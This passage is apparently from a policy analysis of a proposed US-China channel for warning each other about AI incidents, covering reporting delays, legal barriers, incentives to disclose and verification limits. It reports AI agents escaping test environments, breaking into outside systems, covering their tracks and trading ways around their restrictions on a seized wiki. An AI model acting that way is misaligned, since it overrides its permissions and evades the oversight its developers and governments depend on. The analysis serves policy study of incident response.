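| The company discovers the event | About ten weeks for the Philadelphia tip; 54 days for OpenAI's Australian break-in | None |
| The company tells its own government | One to two weeks for the Philadelphia tip and visa forms | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January; "immediately" under the White House demand |
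| A state office informs Washington | No public case | None |
| Washington decides to tell Beijing | No public case | None published |
| The message crosses the line | Seven minutes on the hotline during the Liberty crisis of 1967 | None published |
| The right foreign office reads it | Nearly 36 hours for OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | None published |

A strict reporting deadline would therefore have changed little in Philadelphia. If Anthropic had told the police within an hour of discovery, the police would still have learned of the incident about ten weeks late. A company that took the full 15 days allowed in California after a similar delay in discovery would report in the twelfth week. The state would then have to decide whether to inform Washington, and a faster hotline would save only minutes after that.

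To discover incidents earlier, companies need to monitor their models as they run. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, describes another incident, in April 2026, that went undetected for about three months. In the letter, the office complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught such failures. That may be too harsh, because Anthropic has changed those systems since, but no law in the table would have required the company to look for them. Companies could also limit what a model can reach during tests, as Anthropic has done by restricting some types of internet access.

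The most dangerous incidents might come to light before any company reports them. If an AI system shut down part of a Chinese power grid, the operators would notice within minutes, and the first message would probably be a question from Beijing. American officials would then need to find out which company's model was involved, if any. Each frontier developer would need someone on call at night with the authority to search the company's records and answer the government within hours. Until the companies answered, Washington could send Beijing only a holding reply. The reporting laws require companies to report incidents they find, but set no deadline for searching if a company has found nothing.

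### Warnings from one company to another

A company could also warn a foreign company directly. This would skip several stages in the table and give the facts to engineers who could act on them. There is some evidence that companies respond quickly to each other's failures. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic started reviewing its own evaluation records two days later, according to the letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. OpenAI's disclosure was public, so a Chinese developer could have used it too.

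Private warnings across the Pacific would be harder, because US export-control law can cover technical information as well as products. In June 2026 the US government used that law to order Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most capable models. American rules on hacking tools make an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, which would help with a warning about a software flaw. The exception might not cover a description of how a restricted model got past its safeguards, and a cautious lawyer would want an official answer before anyone sent one.

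Export controls have already disrupted cooperation of this kind. In 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international network of people who handle cyberattacks, suspended Huawei after the US government put the Chinese company on its export blacklist.

Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone from giving information about undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory could therefore tell OpenAI about a flaw in OpenAI's software, but could not privately tell Anthropic about it. Under the Data Security Law, a company also needs official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign police force or court.

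Even where the law allows contact, the companies have little practice in it. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations repair the kinds of software weakness its Mythos model could find. It had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July 2026, none of them Chinese, MacCarthy and Schonander report, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to the model. A Chinese engineer who received an urgent message from Anthropic might therefore have no known contact there to confirm it with. The refusal does not show that Anthropic would keep quiet about an accident, because sharing a powerful hacking tool is a much bigger step than sending a warning.

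The two governments could remove some of these obstacles without a new treaty. The United States could issue a general licence for short incident warnings, and China could exempt them from its vulnerability rules. In the dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose, companies could exchange contact details and agree on a simple format for the warnings.

A company's warning would still lack an assurance that only its government can give. Anthropic could tell a Chinese company that a Claude model had malfunctioned and explain how to block it, but it could not speak for the US armed forces or intelligence agencies. Anthropic would need to send the same message to the US government at the same time, so that officials could add that assurance before the Chinese government drew its own conclusion.

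## Whether a rival would report truthfully

Even if a company reports a serious AI failure to its government within the hour, and the hotline to the rival government works, officials still have to decide whether to warn the rival and how much of the truth to tell. An agreement can influence that decision by changing what they gain or lose by disclosing the failure.

### When a notice is worth sending

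A government gains from sending a notice if:

p·r·L + q·K > c

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the rival misreads the event if nobody announces it |
| r | Share of that chance that a notice removes |
| L | Loss if the rival misreads the event, for instance by retaliating |
| q | Chance that someone exposes the government's silence |
| K | Penalty for the silence, such as lost trust or sanctions |
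| c | Cost of disclosure, including embarrassment and lost secrets |

The first product is the expected loss the notice prevents, and the second is the expected penalty it avoids. The figures in the next table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In every row, r is 0.6, L is 1,000 and c is 10.

| Event | p | q | K | p·r·L | q·K | Total | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
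| Visible missile launch | 0.05 | 0 | Any | 30 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Hidden laboratory incident | 0.005 | 0 | Any | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| The same incident, with a chance of exposure | 0.005 | 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Yes |

In the table, a rival has a one-in-twenty chance of misreading a missile launch, because it can see the launch and may find it alarming. A notice cuts that chance to one in fifty. The expected benefit of giving notice is three times the downside, so the launching government should announce the launch even if nobody would punish it for keeping quiet. This fits the good record of the 1988 launch notices.

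The rival will probably never hear of an accident inside a laboratory, so it is much less likely to misread one. A government that expects no exposure therefore does better to say nothing. If the government sees a one-in-five chance that a journalist, an employee or a foreign spy will reveal the accident, the expected penalty makes reporting the better choice. With these figures, reporting a hidden accident is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure, q, exceeds 0.14. For an accident the rival can see, reporting is worthwhile even without a penalty once p exceeds about one in sixty.

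A government that decides to send a notice can still lie. Suppose a notice that blames a routine network fault would calm the rival as well as the truth would, but would harm the sender by only 2 because it reveals nothing, which is 8 less than the harm from telling the truth. Honesty is then the better choice only if the expected penalty for lying is above 8. With a one-in-five chance of exposure and a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 10, so telling the truth is slightly better. If the chance of exposure falls to one in ten, the expected penalty is 5 and lying is better. Lying about a missile's target makes little sense by comparison, because the rival's sensors will almost certainly expose the lie.

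The penalty for silence may be small in practice. Washington apparently told Beijing nothing about the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded in spring 2026, and it faced few consequences. *Global Times* responded to CNN's report of the incident by calling for cooperation on AI, and eight days after the report the two governments announced the AI incident channel.

### What the inequality leaves out

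The sender has to guess most of these quantities, especially how the rival will interpret an event. The inequality also treats a government as a single decision-maker, but the people disclosure harms are often not those who would suffer most from a clash. A laboratory director or intelligence commander faces embarrassment now, while the whole country would bear the loss from a war, so such people will tend to give c too much weight.

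A notice removes less of the danger once the rival has put its forces on alert, so r falls by the hour. But waiting also makes disclosure less risky, because officials learn what they can safely say. A cautious government may therefore keep delaying.

A message can also make matters worse. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat. This one simulation shows that r could be negative, though not how often such a misreading would happen in a real crisis. Wording agreed in advance, like the ATOM codes of 1976, would lower this risk.

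Finally, the inequality covers only one event at a time, but an honest notice about an embarrassing failure can make the next notice more believable. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and take questions from the Chinese. The incident was already public, so a briefing would have revealed fairly little and shown that Washington was willing to discuss its own companies' failures.

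### What a notice gives away

Governments have good reason to worry that notices will reveal what their systems can do or where they are weak. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
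- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden way into shared software.

They judge that shared protocols, including common standards for reporting AI incidents, carry relatively little of this risk, because negotiators can build them from knowledge both sides already have. Joint testing of models is riskier. To test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, for example, experts may need to discuss the weapon.

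This reply applies better to agreeing on a form than to filling one in. Two governments can agree, without revealing anything, that a notice should give the time, the affected network and whether the system is still running. But when an official fills in the form after a real failure, the rival learns something new. If an American model has entered a Chinese military network, Beijing would learn from the notice that the model could get in and that its developer could not control it.

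But Chinese investigators may find the intrusion anyway, and the notice doesn't have to explain the technique. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the US government work closely with frontier developers to avoid revealing secrets in talks with China, while remembering that companies have their own interests. For a warning channel, the government and developers would have to do this work before a crisis.

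### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a related choice in the early 1960s over permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about American weapons.

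Washington could benefit without getting anything in return, because Americans were safer if the locks stopped a Soviet officer from using a warhead without orders. Washington also didn't have to admit to an accident, so the precedent supports sharing safety methods much more than it supports reporting failures.

Safety methods for AI are harder to separate from the technology's power than a lock on a nuclear warhead, which does not make the explosion any larger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model safer, but it also makes it perform better.

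Even so, the Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under human control. It thinks publishing would benefit the United States even if China does not do the same, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models that people around the world download. The think tank limits this advice to safety research and supports American efforts to protect other technology from Chinese companies.

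A company that discovered how an agent had escaped a test environment could likewise publish the fix for other developers to use without describing the incident, although a skilled engineer might guess what had gone wrong. Publishing the fix would not replace a warning to a country whose network the agent had entered.

### A notice as cover for an attack

A government could attack a rival's power grid and then blame a malfunctioning AI system, hoping to delay the response. A launch notice could similarly disguise an attack, but radar can show when a missile leaves its announced path. The rival would have no comparable way to detect that officials had ordered the attack on its grid.

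An attacker who falsely reports a deliberate network attack as an accident reveals who they are and tells the victim where to look. Attackers usually try to hide their identity, so one whom nobody suspects has little reason to send such a notice. Lying becomes more attractive after the victim has traced the attack, so a notice deserves more belief if it arrives before the victim complains.

The receiver can also disconnect the affected machines and strengthen its defences while it checks whether the activity stops. An agreement should say plainly that a notice never obliges the receiver to relax its defences. The receiver would soon stop believing repeated reports of "accidents" against the same kind of target.

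*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers another kind of deception, in which someone deliberately causes AI incidents to keep limits on AI development in place. It cites a database with 370 AI incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Many of the 211 were probably crimes with no government behind them, but the figures are a reason not to assume that a harmful event was an accident.

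The opposite mistake, taking a real malfunction for an attack, may be just as dangerous. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. These contacts could at least ask questions when a notice looked doubtful.

### When silence misleads

China has a record of leaving American calls unanswered, so officials who have a warning channel should not assume that no warning means no incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks both countries could easily set up a notification system but questions whether they would use it effectively.

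The more officials trust a rival to report accidents, the more its silence could lead them to suspect an attack. Suppose American officials trace an intrusion to a Chinese model and at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe that China would promptly report 80% of accidents and would never report an attack. If several hours pass without a message, they should raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 83%. If they had expected China to report only 20% of accidents, the same silence would raise it to only about 56%.

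The more the officials trust the channel, the more alarmed they will be when China reports nothing through it. But the Chinese government may be silent because it doesn't know about an accident. American companies took weeks to discover some of their models' intrusions in 2026, and there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese companies to be much faster. Officials who assumed that Beijing knew about every accident would misread this kind of silence as a sign of guilt.

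The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing not to draw conclusions from silence and to give at least a holding reply to any direct question. But a government under attack will draw conclusions anyway.

### What outsiders could check

The limits of verification shaped the nuclear agreements. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the gap between the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests could be summed up by the number of inspections allowed each year. The two sides never agreed on that number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the hardest kind to identify from a distance.

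Under the INF Treaty, nuclear inspectors used a detector that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement that could reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers can study the inside of a model, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

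Checking a notice is easier than checking a model, because the receiver can compare some of its claims with events on its own networks.

| Claim in a notice | What the receiver could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Our AI system entered your network on this date | Its own records of access and traffic | Whether the system also entered other networks |
| We have shut the system down | Whether the activity stops | Whether a copy is running elsewhere |
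| Nobody ordered the intrusion | The choice of targets, military movements and intelligence reports | What the people in charge intended |
| An incident took place in a laboratory and nothing escaped | Very little without an informant | Almost everything |

Incidents that reach other people's systems often leave traces. Khalid's article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over a disused German software wiki in spring 2026 and posted on it about 18,000 times, exchanging ways around their restrictions. The later Hugging Face break-in also became public, even though the nearly 700 agents that coordinated it covered their tracks afterward.

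Sometimes the evidence comes from people with no access to the AI system. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that published propaganda so that AI models would be trained on it. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the operation without using the AI systems' records. A government therefore can't assume that it can keep an incident secret by controlling the AI company's records.

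Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on detecting large amounts of computing power, which is much easier to find than an incident. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that six would use satellites to look for hidden facilities and five would protect whistleblowers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites can detect a data centre being built, and thermal cameras may show that it is in use, but satellites are unlikely to reveal whether it runs AI.

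Sensors inside a facility could reveal more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes simulations in which the rhythm of a data centre's electricity use revealed undeclared training, even when the operator tried several ways of hiding it. The method requires a meter on the rival's power supply, and it shows only that the computers are doing something that resembles training. It could miss an incident such as a model breaking into a hospital's computer systems during a test, because the incident might not change the pattern of electricity use.

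In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect that determined states could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The last three, which rely on people, could start sooner. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but an incident can happen in an afternoon.

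Smaller projects are even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to produce about half of the new methods behind two well-known models, and considers a group of chips that small effectively undetectable.

Whistleblowers are the most promising way to expose a hidden laboratory incident, because employees may know about one that no sensor detects. Scher suggests copying an American programme that pays informants on financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and guaranteeing asylum for informants and their families. But an employee who told a foreign government about an accident could be prosecuted as a spy. A confidential channel to the employee's own government would be safer, though it would help only if that government wanted to know about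 accidents.

The chance of exposure is probably higher in the United States, where reporters and members of Congress regularly uncover companies' failures. In the invented example, suppose q is 0.2 for a hidden American incident and 0.05 for a Chinese one. Washington's total is 13, so it reports the incident. Beijing's total is 5.5, so it stays silent, even though both governments face the same losses and use the same calculation. Americans could easily mistake this difference for Chinese bad faith. Better intelligence on Chinese laboratories would bring the two values of q closer together, although Beijing would not want the scrutiny.

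### Keeping chips out of the bargain

American sceptics fear that China will use talks about AI safety to seek relief from export controls on chips. They cite the Geneva meeting of May 2024. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the United States sent technical experts who described shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about the controls.

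MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the mismatch pulled the Geneva discussion toward politics. They would keep chips, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-source models off the agenda. They want each side to explain how it tests and controls its models, without negotiating or making its own safety measures depend on a concession from the other. In July 2026 they thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase.

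This approach suits events where the sender benefits from giving a warning. If Beijing wants to stop Washington from mistaking a Chinese malfunction for an attack, Washington doesn't need to offer chips in return for the message. Bargaining is harder to avoid for hidden incidents, because a government may be better off staying silent. If it demands something in return for reporting them, it may be right that it would otherwise gain little.

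Xiao approaches the problem from the Chinese side and asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That would make meetings easier, but it would also give Beijing a reason to schedule a meeting whenever it expected a new restriction. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics.

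### The dispute over copied models

In the weeks before the September summit, the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers also use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. American officials object to Chinese companies distilling their competitors' models on a large scale.

The dispute grew after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Americans saw how close it came to their best models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. On 8 September, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns." Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Beijing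 called the charge groundless, and Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) covered the dispute as Trump and Xi prepared to meet.

China has made accusations too. According to Xiao, its national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in Anthropic's Claude. Alibaba then stopped its staff from using the model. This is a problem for a warning channel because a truthful report of a security flaw can look much like an attack on a competitor's product.

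The copying dispute could discourage notices in both countries. A Chinese company may fear that reporting a failure will raise questions about how it trained the model, while an American company may fear that the details will help someone copy its technology. An incident form should therefore leave out training methods, and the governments could agree not to use notices as evidence in the dispute. That promise would be hard to enforce, but a government that broke it would probably receive fewer notices afterwards.

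Observers disagree about how much trust the channel needs. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Lim and Kok, expects nothing substantive until the two sides have built mutual trust. But Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says a notification system only requires them to recognise shared vulnerabilities. Xiao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, thinks progress in official talks probably needs at least some confidence.

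In the inequality, trust mostly affects r, because a notice prevents nothing if the receiver doesn't believe it. But the receiver doesn't need to trust it much. In the visible launch example, a notice is worth sending as long as it removes more than a fifth of the danger. Distrust matters more when the receiver can't check the message, as with a hidden laboratory incident.

Khalid argues against filling the talks with grievances and notes that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either the German wiki incident or the Hugging Face break-in. Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models would not have prevented either one. Xiao reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident. Anyone could have downloaded the model, so this was not cooperation between governments, but it shows that people in an emergency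 may use a tool from a country their government distrusts.

### Confidence-building or binding limits

Lonergan would judge the channel by whether it reduces secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments see AI as central to their rivalry and are unlikely to give up an advantage. But both also fear miscalculation, a concern China described in a 2021 position paper on military AI. A voluntary channel lets them act on that fear without slowing their own companies. By this standard, the channel would be worthwhile if it prevented even one serious misunderstanding, and it could succeed without inspectors.

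Lonergan adds that Beijing also considers how AI risks could affect the Communist Party's hold on power. That concern might make party leaders want early news of a dangerous American model, but it might also make them especially reluctant to admit that a Chinese one had escaped control.

For people who fear that humans could lose control of AI, this standard leaves out the main danger. A notice can stop a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't undo the damage. If an AI system disabled power grids in both countries, a prompt and honest message might prevent a war, but both countries would still be without power.

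The Center for American Progress therefore treats an emergency line as only the first of five steps. It also wants the governments to define a genuine security threat, meet regularly and discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models so that researchers have time to learn how to control them. Scher starts from a stricter proposal, an international ban on building superintelligence until developers can do it safely, along with controls on chips and research.

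Arms limits depend on verification much more than notices do. If one government obeyed a ban while the other secretly kept building, the first could fall badly behind. A government that sends an honest notice and gets none back loses much less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* calls a deal extremely unlikely today but argues that Washington can make one more likely later. Its author, Chris McGuire, worked on AI policy toward China under President Biden and on arms control with Russia before that. Another article from the council is more sceptical and describes China's record of keeping arms control commitments as poor. But sending a notice is a smaller commitment than limiting a weapon, and China has kept a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009.

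MacCarthy and Schonander reject even shared norms as a goal for the current talks. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) takes a position between theirs and the case for a treaty. Singer thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious, but warns that an arrangement limited to what both sides can accept today could become obsolete as the technology changes.

A record of past notices might eventually help governments decide whether they need limits, but it would be weak evidence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* makes a similar point about lifting limits, warning that a quiet period under strict limits does not show that development would stay safe without them. A lack of notices would be even harder to interpret, since it could mean either that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them.

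American officials treat limits on AI and incident warnings separately. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development because he thought China would not join one. Twelve days later he proposed the incident warnings to Chinese officials. Some advocates of limits may worry that leaders will use the warning channel as an excuse to do nothing more, but there is no evidence of that yet.
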